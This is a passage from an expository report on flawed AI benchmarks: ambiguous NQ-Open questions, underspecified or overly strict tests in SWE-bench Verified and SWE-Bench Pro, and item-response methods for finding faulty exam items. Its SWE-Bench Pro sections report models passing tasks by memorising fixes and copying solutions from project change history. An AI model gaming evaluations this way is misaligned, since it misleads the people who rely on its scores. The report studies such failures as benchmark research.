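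For the development and test sets, two workers searched separately. A third worker, the validator, then checked their lists and could combine the valid answers into a new list. For the training set, one worker searched and nobody checked the answers. At the published rates of 75 cents per search and 15 cents per validation, the workers' pay came to about $14,000.

| Set | Questions | One answer | Two | Three | Four or more |
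|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 10,036 | 53% | 24% | 14% | 10% |
| Development | 2,002 | 49% | 23% | 14% | 13% |
| Test | 2,004 | 44% | 24% | 16% | 16% |

About 49% of the 14,042 NQ-Open questions in this work are ambiguous. The share is 47% in the training set, 51% in the development set and 56% in the test set, so the finding people usually cite, that over half of NQ-Open is ambiguous, holds only for the development and test sets. The count leaves out some of the least clear questions, because workers could skip any they found ill-formed, too subjective or too ambiguous, such as "When did the new tax cuts go into effect?"

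Min and colleagues sorted 100 items from the development set by what the question left unspecified. Some items fit more than one type, so the shares add up to 121%.

| What is open | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Which event | 39% | Two *Grey's Anatomy* characters marry informally in season 5 and legally in season 7 |
| Which property | 27% | A season of *Seven Deadly Sins* has 25 episodes, or 26 with a bonus episode |
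| Which person or thing | 23% | Two American football players are called Clay Matthews |
| Which kind of answer | 16% | The singer of a song may be the group or its lead vocalist |
| Which time | 13% | "The new *Family Guy* season" changes every year |
| Several questions in one | 3% | Who was British prime minister and viceroy during the Quit India movement? |

The last type differs from the others because it involves no choice between readings. Someone who asks for the prime minister and the viceroy wants both names.

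### More searching finds more ambiguity

The training and development questions come from the same part of Natural Questions, and the rise from 47% to 51% is too large to attribute to chance with this many questions, so it is probably due to the second searcher and the validator. The rise may understate the effect of the extra effort, because Min and colleagues used the shortest list whenever they had accepted more than one for a question.

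The test set's 56% has a different explanation. NQ-Open includes a question if at least one of the original annotators found a short answer to it. One annotator checked each development question, and five checked each test question. A question for which half of all annotators would find a short answer had a 50% chance of entering the development set but a 97% chance of entering the test set. The test set therefore has more hard questions, and these seem to be ambiguous more often.

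Min and colleagues compared two workers' lists using an F1 score computed on answers instead of words. If one worker lists both *Harry Potter* dates and the other lists only one, they score 67 out of 100. The average across the development set was 60.8. Since the lists matched exactly for 37% of questions, the average for the rest was about 38. Validators accepted both lists for another 39% of questions, so many of the differences were harmless. In the remaining 24%, one worker had missed a valid answer or included a wrong one.

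When two members of the research team redid 50 validations, their judgments scored 89.0 against the workers'. People therefore agree fairly well on whether a given answer is valid, but they are much less reliable at finding valid answers. The five original annotators of each test question agreed in only 49.2% of pairs. Min and colleagues attribute this largely to ambiguity, although their comparison also counted two spellings of the same answer as a disagreement.

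*A²Search* (2025) used an automated search. It collected answers from five search-equipped language models and automatically checked for evidence supporting any answer outside the key. It found valid alternatives for 12.7% of questions in Natural Questions, 11.1% in HotpotQA and 7.0% in TriviaQA. The Natural Questions figure is about a quarter of what human searchers found. But the models' task was to answer each question, not to list alternatives, so the search could detect a second reading only if a model's answer happened to reflect it.

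### Readings that no asker had in mind

Someone who asks when a *Harry Potter* film came out almost certainly wants the date it reached cinemas. The person who typed the query had one meaning in mind, but Min and colleagues paid workers to find other interpretations. This is largely why Huang and colleagues did not use AmbigNQ's labels directly. *CondAmbigQA* (2025) similarly found that many "ambiguous" questions in earlier datasets had answers that did not differ meaningfully.

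Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, rechecked 2,000 AmbigNQ questions by hand with a stricter rule. Two answers belonged to one interpretation if a single reply could include both without making either incorrect, irrelevant or misleading. They therefore merged answers that formed a list (such as the filming locations of a *Pirates of the Caribbean* film), gave different levels of detail (such as the peak, state and country where the oldest bristlecone pine stands) or named aspects of one thing (such as a band and its vocalist).

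Lee and colleagues set aside 321 questions whose answers change over time. Of the other 1,679, they moved 206 from ambiguous to unambiguous and 15 the other way, which left 414 ambiguous. So 605 must originally have been labeled ambiguous, and the recount overturned about a third of those labels but only 1.4% of the unambiguous ones. If the same rates held for the whole development set, about 34% of its questions would still be ambiguous under this strict count, down from 51%. This is a rough figure, since they balanced their sample across types of question and left out the ones whose answers change over time.

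The recount would probably still include the *Harry Potter* question, because Lee and colleagues kept a very similar one about when *The Simpsons* first aired on television. The family first appeared in a short cartoon in April 1987 and got their own prime-time show in December 1989.

Lee and colleagues' rule suits an assistant deciding whether to ask the user what they meant, but it is less suitable for judging a benchmark item. Naming the state where the bristlecone pine grows is compatible with naming the peak, so the assistant has no need to ask. A grader whose answer key lists only the peak will still reject the state. Some of the 206 questions they cleared can therefore produce unfair grades.

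Nobody checked whether the answer keys always follow the reading that the asker meant. If they did, far-fetched readings would do little harm. NQ-Open accepts an average of 1.2 different answers per question in the development set, while AmbigNQ's workers found an average of 2.1 across the whole dataset. For the question of who played Kelly on *The Drew Carey Show*, the workers found four actresses, each playing a different character called Kelly or Kellie. NQ-Open's key has only Cynthia Watros, so it would reject Brett Butler, the answer that Min and colleagues' own model gave.

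Min and colleagues also looked at 15 questions for which that model had given just one of several valid answers. Its answer was arguably the most likely one in four cases, but in the other 11 they found it hard to argue for any answer over the rest. The sample is tiny and the judgements are their own, but the results suggest that most of these questions don't simply have one natural reading and a few far-fetched ones.

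### Answers that depend on time and place

The 321 questions that Lee and colleagues set aside make up 16% of their sample. In *SituatedQA*, Zhang and Choi (2021) had already asked three workers per question whether the answer depended on when or where someone asked it, and concluded that it did for a similar share of NQ-Open, roughly 16.5%.

Min and colleagues' figure for time seems to be lower, at about 7% of the development set. Their table gives 13%, but the 100 items in it were evidently all ambiguous. Zhang and Choi give a good reason why the AmbigQA figure is too low. People normally assume a question is about the present, so they don't think of "Who is the environment minister?" as ambiguous, even though the answer was different a few years ago.

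The share varies widely with the source of the questions. The table gives the workers' raw votes on whether the answer depends on time, for Natural Questions and three other collections.

| Source | Yes | Maybe |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, answer in running text | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Natural Questions, answer in a table | 41.6% | 3.7% |
| WebQuestions | 29.9% | 10.4% |
| TyDi QA (English) | 23.5% | 14.1% |
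| MS MARCO | 13.6% | 26.4% |

Wikipedia tends to put sports records and episode lists in tables, which would explain the 41.6%. Zhang and Choi deliberately included many questions of this kind, so the share of time-dependent questions in their finished dataset, 28% to 36%, is not an estimate for Natural Questions as a whole.

Questions whose answers depend on place are harder to count, because annotators of earlier datasets had often rejected them as unclear. Zhang and Choi made their own by deleting locations from existing questions. For example, the answer to "When was the last time states were created?" is 1959 in the United States and 1996 in Nigeria. Workers judged that place affected the answer to 37% to 46% of the shortened questions, depending on the set. These percentages don't measure how often real users leave out a location.

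When Zhang and Choi gave a search-based model the shortened questions with no location, it got 24% of the American answers right, 10% of the Indian answers, and 3% of the answers for rarely mentioned places. So someone asking from the United States was much more likely to get a useful reply than someone elsewhere, although the American and Indian figures come from only 42 and 20 questions.

Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, trained a small classifier to recognise questions whose answers change, and ran it on 500 questions from each of six benchmarks. It flagged 18% of Natural Questions, 10% of HotpotQA and 6% of TriviaQA. Three different methods have now given 16%, 16.5% and 18% for questions from Natural Questions. Counts of ambiguity agree far less well, probably because it is easier to decide whether a fact can change than whether a reading is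 plausible.

Questions whose answers change over time can be sound when a benchmark comes out and become defective later. The answer key in Natural Questions gives Beijing as the host of the next Winter Olympics. Pletenev and colleagues corrected this to Milan in 2025, but that answer became outdated when the Milan games took place in February 2026. A model with current knowledge would now be marked wrong under either key.

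### Why one count exceeds 50% and another is below 2%

Malaviya and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify chat queries, and it labelled only 1.87% "ambiguous". The gap between that figure and AmbigNQ's 51% is partly due to the type of query. AmbigNQ contains only questions with short factual answers, for which two readings usually lead to different names or dates. Most chat queries are open-ended, and one long reply can cover several readings.

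Lee and colleagues judged 25% of the AmbigNQ questions they kept to be ambiguous. By the same standard, they found ambiguity in only 4 of 1,013 requests (0.4%) from Dolly-15K, a collection of instructions written by people. They had chosen general questions and brainstorming tasks from Dolly because they expected those to be open-ended, so 0.4% may be too low for chat queries in general. Even so, careful human readers can arrive at a figure below 2%.

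The labels differ as well. Malaviya and colleagues defined "ambiguous" narrowly and labelled missing information separately. Many of AmbigNQ's questions would fit the second label because they lack a year or a version. Counting queries with either label raises the chat figure from 1.87% to between 18% and 20%.

The rest of the gap has to do with research. Lee and colleagues judged 414 AmbigNQ questions ambiguous, and they call all of them "knowledge-dependent", meaning that the question is well formed but a reader needs outside knowledge to notice the second reading. "What is the capital of Georgia?" looks clear to someone who thinks of only one Georgia. Min and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from the question alone whether it was ambiguous. It was right 67% of the time, compared with 60% for always giving the more common verdict.

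A model that reads only the question can count too few ambiguous questions, but Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that it can also count far too many. They asked ten language models to judge 1,000 AmbigNQ questions, 575 of which were ambiguous according to the original workers' labels. The last column of the table below combines the two rates they report.

| Model | Ambiguous questions flagged | Unambiguous questions flagged | All questions flagged |
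|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 62% | 72% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 30% | 44% |
| GPT-4 | 15% | 6% | 11% |

Su and Cardie's prompt was much broader than Malaviya and colleagues'. It told the models to call a question ambiguous if it lacked context or could refer to different entities or time periods. With that prompt, GPT-4o flagged 72% of these questions, nearly forty times the share it flagged among the chat queries. Reading the question alone therefore doesn't always produce a low count, but it does make the choice of questions to flag less accurate. GPT-4o even flagged 65% of the rewritten versions, which the workers had worded so that each would have a single answer.

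Su and Cardie then gave the models Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question. They emphasise that the passages mostly made the models more likely to call a question unambiguous and did not reliably help them spot ambiguous ones. But their figures also show that the models got better at telling the two kinds of question apart. The gap between how often they flagged ambiguous questions and how often they flagged unambiguous ones grew for nine of the ten models. For GPT-4o it grew from 18 to 27 percentage points, though with the passages GPT-4o still missed 38% of the questions for which people had found several answers. None of the ten models is current, and newer ones may use the passages better.

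## Engineers' reviews of coding tasks

Reviewers of a coding benchmark have more information than the people who searched for second answers to Google queries, who had only the question and Wikipedia. The reviewers can read the task description, the hidden tests and the original developers' solution, so they can check whether the tests depend on something the description leaves out. OpenAI ran three large reviews of this kind between 2024 and 2026, all on benchmarks from the SWE-bench family. The second and third covered benchmarks that people had already screened for this fault, and reviewers still found many defective tasks in both.

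### How SWE-bench grades a code change

SWE-bench takes its 2,294 tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Each task starts from an issue (a bug report or feature request) in one of twelve open-source Python projects. When developers resolve an issue, they submit a pull request containing the changed code and usually tests of the change. SWE-bench gives an agent (a language model with tools for reading and editing files) the issue's text and the project's code from before the fix. The agent edits the code without seeing the tests.

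OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two groups of tests. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass after the developers' fix, so passing them should mean the agent has resolved the issue. Tests in the second group pass both before and after the fix, and catch edits that break something else. An agent gets credit only if its code passes every test in both groups.

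Hidden tests are fair as long as they check only what the description covers. *Relic* (2026) states the rule that a benchmark may hide test instances but should not hide requirements. If the description calls for correct handling of all valid JSON files, it is fair to test the agent on a JSON file it has never seen, but not on a YAML file, because the description never mentions that format. SWE-bench's tests often break this rule because developers wrote them to check one particular fix, after settling details that the issue had left open.

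One task comes from scikit-learn, a machine learning library. A user reported that a function accepts an argument called `copy` but ignores it, and ended the issue by asking whether they had missed anything. A programmer could reasonably make the argument work, remove it, or leave it in place with a warning that it does nothing. The developers chose the warning, and their test passes only if the code issues a `DeprecationWarning` containing a particular 20-word message, which includes the version that deprecated the argument and the version that will remove it. They settled on the wording in the pull request discussion, which the agent cannot see. An agent that made `copy` work would fail, and so would one that added the right kind of warning in its own words.

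### Three reviews for each of 1,699 tasks

OpenAI recruited 93 developers with Python experience to review 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. The developers first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled carefully. They did not need to know the projects beforehand, but they had time to study the code. Three developers independently reviewed each task, rating how underspecified the description was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. Each rating was on a scale from 0 to 3, and a 2 or 3 meant the task was unfit for use.

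The reviewers flagged 38.3% of tasks for underspecified descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI filtered out 68.3% of the tasks for these or other serious problems. It picked 500 of the remaining tasks to form SWE-bench Verified, which became the standard coding benchmark in announcements of new models.

The first two percentages add up to 99.4%, but only 68.3% of tasks had any serious problem, so at least 31.1% had both an underspecified description and unfair tests. That is at least four in five of the tasks with an underspecified description. Such overlap makes sense if both labels often describe the same mismatch, since a reviewer can blame the description for omitting a detail or the tests for depending on it.

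All three figures also depend on how OpenAI combined the reviews. It used the most severe of the three ratings, so one reviewer's objection was enough to remove a task. OpenAI acknowledges that this probably removed some good tasks, which it accepted in order to be more confident in the ones it kept.

To estimate how much the rule matters, suppose each reviewer flags a share p of tasks, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of three flags a task is then 1 − (1 − p)³, which equals 38.3% when p is about 15%. The table repeats this calculation for both labels and adds the results that stricter rules would have given.

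| Label | At least one of three (reported) | Each reviewer, if independent | At least two, if independent | All three, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified description | 38.3% | 15% | 6% | 0.3% |
| Unfair tests | 61.1% | 27% | 18% | 2% |

Real reviewers do not flag tasks independently, because some faults are much easier to notice than others. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) uses the individual ratings OpenAI released to select 112 excluded tasks whose tests all three reviewers had faulted. That is 6.6% of the 1,699 tasks, more than three times the 2% in the table.

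A beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own probability of being flagged, can fit both the 61.1% and the 6.6%. Under this model, the average reviewer faulted the tests in about 31% of tasks, and a majority of a task's reviewers did so in about 26%. These estimates suggest that using the most severe label produced a share of tasks with unfair tests more than twice as high as a majority vote would have. The majority rate for underspecified descriptions is probably also higher than the table's 6%, and well below 38.3%.

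*SWE-sweep* (2026) gives a smaller example from a newer benchmark. Four reviewers checked whether the hidden tests for 50 bugs would accept any reasonable fix. All four approved the tests for 47 bugs, and three of the four approved them for the other 3. The share of bugs with unfair tests would therefore be 0% under a majority rule and 6% under OpenAI's rule.

The developers of Agentless, a coding system, found a much lower rate than 38.3% when they inspected the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of SWE-bench. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that they found 10.0% of the descriptions lacked necessary information, such as a required name or an exact string. The tasks and criteria differ from OpenAI's, but a single team's judgement is more comparable to the 15% rate for one reviewer than to the 38.3% flagged by at least one of three.

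Model scores suggest that the filter removed many bad tasks, though most of these were probably solvable. Using Agentless, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified. If it would have solved 33.2% of all the tasks that passed the filter, it solved about 8% of those that failed. The difference could be partly because the rejected tasks were harder, but OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty.

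A fault that all three reviewers miss goes undetected under even the strictest rule. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) describes two common errors in labels of this kind. Annotators sometimes accept a description whose key information is behind an external link, or tests that check for an exact error message the description never gives. The scikit-learn example has the second fault.

### What the first review missed

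In June 2025, the research group Epoch AI published *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), which reports that none of the five best systems on the leaderboard had solved 85 of the benchmark's tasks. Brand and Denain examined 40 of these by hand and judged 14 (35%) invalid. If the same rate holds for all 85, about 6% of the benchmark is invalid. If it also holds for tasks that only one or two of the systems had solved, the figure rises to 10%. Their overall estimate was between 5% and 10%.

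The reviewers deliberately used a strict standard. For example, they counted one task as invalid because the issue mentioned a failure with negative hours while the tests also covered negative minutes. Many programmers would have fixed both without being told.

OpenAI's second audit, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), covers 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. The audit found material faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

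| Fault | Share of the 138 | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which enforce details of one solution | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests, which check for functions the description omits | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

A task in the first group comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is a request for pylint to read type hints, which are notes in code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' solution includes a new helper function, `get_annotation`, and the test file imports it by name. An agent can add the requested feature without a function of that name, but the import then fails before the tests can check whether the feature works.

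A task from sympy, an algebra program, shows the second kind of fault. The developers fixed three issues in one function with a single pull request. The task description includes only one of them, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described issue correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited. It chose ones that a strong model often failed, and defective tasks are more common among those. The 82 defective tasks are 16.4% of the 500, so at least 16% of the benchmark was defective, even if the 362 unreviewed tasks were all sound. An audit of tasks that a model often fails will seldom find tests that are too easy to pass.

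The minimum is higher than the top of Brand and Denain's range, and the negative minutes make it unlikely that their leniency explains the gap. The amount of checking is a better explanation, since OpenAI had at least six reviewers per task and followed up every objection. AmbigQA's count of ambiguous Google queries also rose when more people searched for other answers.

These faults also make high scores harder to interpret. If the 82 tasks were impossible, the highest score a model could legitimately reach would be 83.6%. The record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, so leading models seemed to be close to that limit. Yet some models were passing tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible.

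### Remembering the original fix

GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One came from Django, a framework for building websites. The task's hidden tests use a new parameter called `edit_only`, a name that the description doesn't explicitly require. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 wrote that Django had added `edit_only` in about version 4.1 or 4.2. It had evidently learned this from Django's later release notes.

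OpenAI then tested for memorisation more widely. GPT-5 probed three models about each SWE-bench Verified task for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. The three were a chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each could reproduce details of some original fixes or task descriptions. In one case, Gemini produced details of the description and the exact code change from little more than the task's identification number.

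This shows that the models had seen some of the solutions, but not how much memory raised their scores. GPT-5 could see each solution while it questioned the models, although a second check was meant to remove cases where it had revealed too much. A model may also recall a fix under questioning but not use it in an ordinary attempt. OpenAI reports that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but it doesn't say how many of the 31 surprising passes had each cause. Some may have been lucky guesses, or tasks that the reviewers had wrongly thought impossible.

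Memorization helps a model more on an underspecified task than on a clear one. Without having seen the fix, a capable programmer could still repair a clearly described bug, but could only guess an arbitrary name that the tests require. The defective tasks therefore favour models that have memorized the project's history, an advantage that doesn't carry over to a company's private code.

Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, measured how missing names affect failure rates, using 98 tasks from the SWE-Milestone benchmark and 35 published runs by coding agents. An automated audit found that 25 of the tasks had tests that depended on a name or file path the description neither gave nor implied. Parts of the code with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one.

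The agents passed in the other 19.4% of runs. When Ding removed a single hidden name from the reference solution, the tests no longer compiled in 126 of 128 cases, so the agents that passed must nearly always have used the developers' exact name. The pass rates alone can't show whether they remembered it or guessed it.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026 OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale AI had designed to avoid these problems. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, collected 1,865 larger tasks and published 731 of them. They used private code and open-source projects whose licences discourage commercial use in training, to reduce the chance that models had trained on the solutions. They also had people rewrite the issues and, where needed, add a list of requirements and the names of functions and classes that the tests use. If a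 test checks for an exact error message, the requirements should include that message.

Five months later OpenAI withdrew its advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter first examined the descriptions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then ran the tests for those 286 and explored each project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. In a separate review, five trained software engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks.

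OpenAI sorted the faults into four categories. Overly strict tests enforce details that the description leaves open. Underspecified prompts omit requirements that the tests enforce and a reader could not reasonably infer. In the February audit, OpenAI had called these narrow and wide tests, respectively. The newer name for wide tests places the fault in the description instead of the tests, although the mismatch is the same. Low-coverage tests check too little and can accept an incomplete solution. Misleading prompts point towards behaviour that the tests reject. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from Open Library, an online book catalogue, where the description called for one space in a piece of text but the test required two.

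| Result for the 731 public tasks | Agents and a researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken | 200 (27.4%) | 249 (34.1%) |
| Broken mainly because of low-coverage tests | 30 (4.1%) | 69 (9.4%) |
| Broken mainly for another reason | 170 (23.3%) | 180 (24.7%) |

The last row, which is the first row minus the second, shows that the two reviews nearly agree on how many tasks have a fault that would usually make passing harder. Most of the gap between 27.4% and 34.1% comes from tests that are too easy to pass. The agreement is less exact than the totals suggest, because engineers often gave a task several labels, and the two reviews matched on categories in only 74% of cases.

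Overly strict tests were the most common fault, according to Faros AI's *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first*. Faros AI sells a competing way of scoring code, so it has an interest in the benchmark's failings, but it also examined 152 solutions that had failed the tests in about 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks and that its own scoring model had rated highly. A language model compared each solution with the official fix. Most of the rejections were not the tests' fault, since the model judged only 23% of the solutions, about 35, to be valid with a different design. It judged another 47% to be near misses with a real error, such as a broken import.

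OpenAI's estimate of about 30% could be too low or too high. Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, and any defective ones among them would raise the total. The engineers saw only tasks that the filter had flagged, so they may have been inclined to look for faults, although they formed a first opinion before seeing the filter's analysis. Outsiders can't settle the matter because OpenAI has not published its labels for individual tasks, as Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. OpenAI did publish such labels in 2024, which let others count unanimous verdicts and find errors.

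Repairing a task and regrading the same solutions gives more direct evidence than a reviewer's opinion. *Longtail-SWE* (2026) did this while building a benchmark for less common programming languages. One task required a program to start accepting descriptions stored in a format called a binary. Claude Opus 5.5 tried three times, and each solution added the new format while still accepting the older one. All three did what the task description required but failed a check on the older format. After the benchmark's developers repaired the tests, all three passed.

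The repairs could also lower a score. In another task, the original tests checked only some of the error types in the description, so an incomplete solution passed them but failed the repaired tests. Fixing a benchmark's tests can therefore change results in both directions, and the overall score may not show these changes.

### How models passed 80% of a benchmark with 30% broken tasks

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score above 70% is possible even if 30% of the tasks are broken, because a "broken" task is one whose result is unreliable, and a model can still pass it.

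The model's score of 80.3% means it passed about 587 of the 731 tasks. By the agents' count, 531 tasks are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 of the 200 broken ones, even if it solved every sound task. By the engineers' count, 249 tasks are broken, and the model must have passed at least 105 of them.

Low-coverage tests make a task easier, which explains some of these passes but not all of them. Even if the model passed every sound task and every task with low-coverage tests, 26 of its passes by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers', would have come from tasks with other faults. The real number is probably higher, because a model is unlikely to solve every sound task.

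A model can pass such a task by finding the missing detail in the project's existing code, for example by copying the style of similar functions. OpenAI's agents looked for such clues and tried to exclude tasks where nearby code supplied the detail, but they may have missed some. A model may also guess a conventional name correctly, especially if it has learned how programmers usually name things.

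Another possibility is that the model remembers the fix. In February, OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of memorisation in SWE-Bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete original fix word for word. But Ganhotra reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April, it attached a note about evidence of memorisation to the model's SWE-Bench Pro score.

In June 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding agents after finding that some models had copied the solution from the project's change history, according to The Decoder. Copying the solution makes up for a missing requirement as effectively as having memorized it, because the copied code already has the right names and messages.

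Because models can pass faulty tasks in these ways, the score is hard to interpret. On a broken task, a good solution may fail and an incomplete or remembered one may pass. These errors partly cancel in the total, so 80.3% could overstate or understate programming ability. They don't necessarily change how models rank; in Ding's study, removing the affected tests left the ranking largely intact.

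### Descriptions that give too much away

The sections that Deng and colleagues added to SWE-Bench Pro's descriptions have also drawn the opposite complaint, that they give the agent too much information. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, a competing benchmark, uses one SWE-Bench Pro task as an example of an "over-specified" prompt. The task is to add Google Books as a source of information for Open Library. Its description has 6,008 characters and includes about 39 names or other symbols from the code. Snorkel AI argues that experienced engineers receive much shorter requests and have to work out the rest themselves.

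Deng and colleagues tested how much the added sections affected scores. With the full description, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7%. With only the problem statement, the scores fell to 8.4% and 8.2%. They say the scores fell because models produce a wider variety of solutions without the extra details, and the tests reject valid solutions that don't match the original.

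The scores are consistent with both that explanation and Snorkel AI's complaint. A list of expected behaviours and function names also divides a large task into smaller steps and tells the agent what the original developers decided to build. Without the list, some models may have failed because their code was wrong. To find out how much each cause contributed, engineers would have to read the solutions that failed under the short description and judge whether they worked.

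*Patch correctness in automated program repair* treats the original issue and the version with added requirements as different tasks. The first measures whether an agent can resolve an issue as users wrote it, and the second measures whether it can carry out a detailed specification. Either can be worth measuring, but a benchmark's developers should state which one they chose and where the added requirements came from. Requirements that someone wrote after reading the tests may make the task description match the tests but also make the task less like real work.

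Snorkel AI keeps the descriptions short and changes the grader. For its feature tasks, an AI agent writes tests to fit each submitted solution, following instructions from human experts. A solution can then use its own function names and still pass. Tailoring the tests this way is like accepting several answers to a factual question, but it also makes the score depend on whether the agent can tell a valid alternative from a mistake.

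Another option is to write the description and the tests together. Ding compared four more benchmarks and found that the share of tasks whose tests relied on unstated details seemed to depend on how developers had built the tasks. It was a third or more where the descriptions came from release notes or language model summaries, and almost none where developers had screened the tasks for this problem or written them to match their tests.

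## Finding unclear exam questions from the pattern of model answers

OpenAI needed teams of engineers to review a few hundred coding tasks. Benchmarks of school and university questions are often much larger. MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, has about 14,000 questions. To decide which questions to read first, researchers can borrow a method from educational testing and look at who got each one right. If strong candidates fail a question that weak candidates pass, the question is probably flawed. In a benchmark the candidates are language models, and the check takes almost no extra work once they have taken the test.

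### A question that strong models fail

GSM8K, a benchmark of primary-school maths problems, has a question about James, who hires a carriage from 5 PM to 9 PM. One hour is free, the first paid hour costs 15 dollars, and each hour after that is "twice the cost". If the price doubles every hour, James pays 15 + 30 + 60 = 105 dollars. If each later hour costs twice as much as the first paid hour, he pays 15 + 30 + 30 = 75. The answer key gives 75. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, report that 107 of 134 models answered 105, including all the leading reasoning models.

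Suppose five models take a ten-question test that includes this question.

| Model | Total score | An ordinary question | The carriage question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | Right | Wrong |
| B | 8 | Right | Wrong |
| C | 6 | Right | Right |
| D | 4 | Wrong | Right |
| E | 3 | Wrong | Right |

The item-total correlation measures how closely success on one question goes with the total score:

r = Cov(X, S) / (σ(X) × σ(S)).

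Here X is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, S is the total score, and σ is the standard deviation. The covariance is the average of X × S minus the product of the two averages. For the ordinary question this is (9 + 8 + 6)/5 − 0.6 × 6 = 1.0. The standard deviations are 0.49 and 2.28, so r is about 0.90. For the carriage question the covariance is (6 + 4 + 3)/5 − 0.6 × 6 = −1.0, and r is about −0.90. (Each total includes the question itself, which pulls r upwards a little. Without it, the carriage question's r is −0.93.)

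Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) show in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* why a negative r is suspicious. They assume that a model's average score, which benchmarks commonly report, captures everything its answers reveal about its ability. If so, the answers fit the Rasch model, in which a language model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty z correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − z)). This probability rises with ability for every question, so models that get one question right should be more likely to get the others right, and r should be positive.

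A negative r therefore means that the question is faulty, that the assumption is wrong, or that the result is due to chance. The assumption can be wrong even for a sound question if the question tests a different skill from the rest of the benchmark. Chance matters most when there are few models. If luck alone decided which three of the five models passed the carriage question, those three would be the three weakest one time in ten.

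### A curve for each question

Item response theory fits a curve to each question, showing how the chance of a right answer changes with ability. The two-parameter version is

P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where σ now stands for the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). The parameter b is the question's difficulty, the ability at which the chance of success is one half, and a is the steepness of the curve. The four-parameter version adds a floor c and a ceiling d:

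P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b)).

The floor allows for weak models that guess correctly. The ceiling is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model gives the answer in the key, so it should be close to 1 for a sound question.

Land and Bikel fit each question twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and compare the average log-likelihood per model, ℓ, which is higher when the curve fits the answers better:

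Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1).

A positive Δℓ means that the answers fit a curve that falls towards zero as ability increases better than they fit a rising one. In the example, no rising curve fits the carriage question well. The best is a flat line at 0.6, the share of models that passed, which gives 0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4 = −0.67. A falling curve can drop steeply between models C and B and match all five answers, which gives almost 0. So Δℓ is about 0.67 for the carriage question and about −0.67 for the ordinary one. Answers from real models are noisier, and the faulty items that Land and Bikel print mostly have values between 0.08 and 0.4.

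When Truong and colleagues used 114 models, 98% of the 100 most suspicious items turned out to have wrong labels. The figure fell to 90% with 29 models and 71% with seven. They recommend using 60 to 80 models, drawn from at least ten organisations because models from the same developer tend to make the same mistakes.

### Unclear wording, wrong keys and faulty graders

Earlier revisions of benchmarks used a simpler signal, which was whether a model got the question wrong. For *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave questions from fifteen benchmarks to several leading models and read every question that at least one model got wrong. They removed badly written questions and corrected wrong answer keys. Their revision of GSM8K is called GSM8K-Platinum.

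| Benchmark | Questions | Badly written | Wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 300 | 26 | 1 |
| SVAMP (simpler maths problems) | 300 | 27 | 3 |
| MMLU high school mathematics | 270 | 2 | 0 |
| TabFact (claims about tables) | 200 | 27 | 3 |
| Three reading benchmarks | 750 | 193 | 16 |

Bad wording was much more common than wrong answer keys, but the "badly written" category includes more than underspecified questions. It also covers contradictions, such as a GSM8K problem that begins with ten cattle stalls and ends with twenty. In the reading benchmarks, many of the faulty questions were so open-ended that nobody could list all the acceptable answers. The GSM8K row adds up to 9% of the sample, although the paper elsewhere gives the error rate as 5%.

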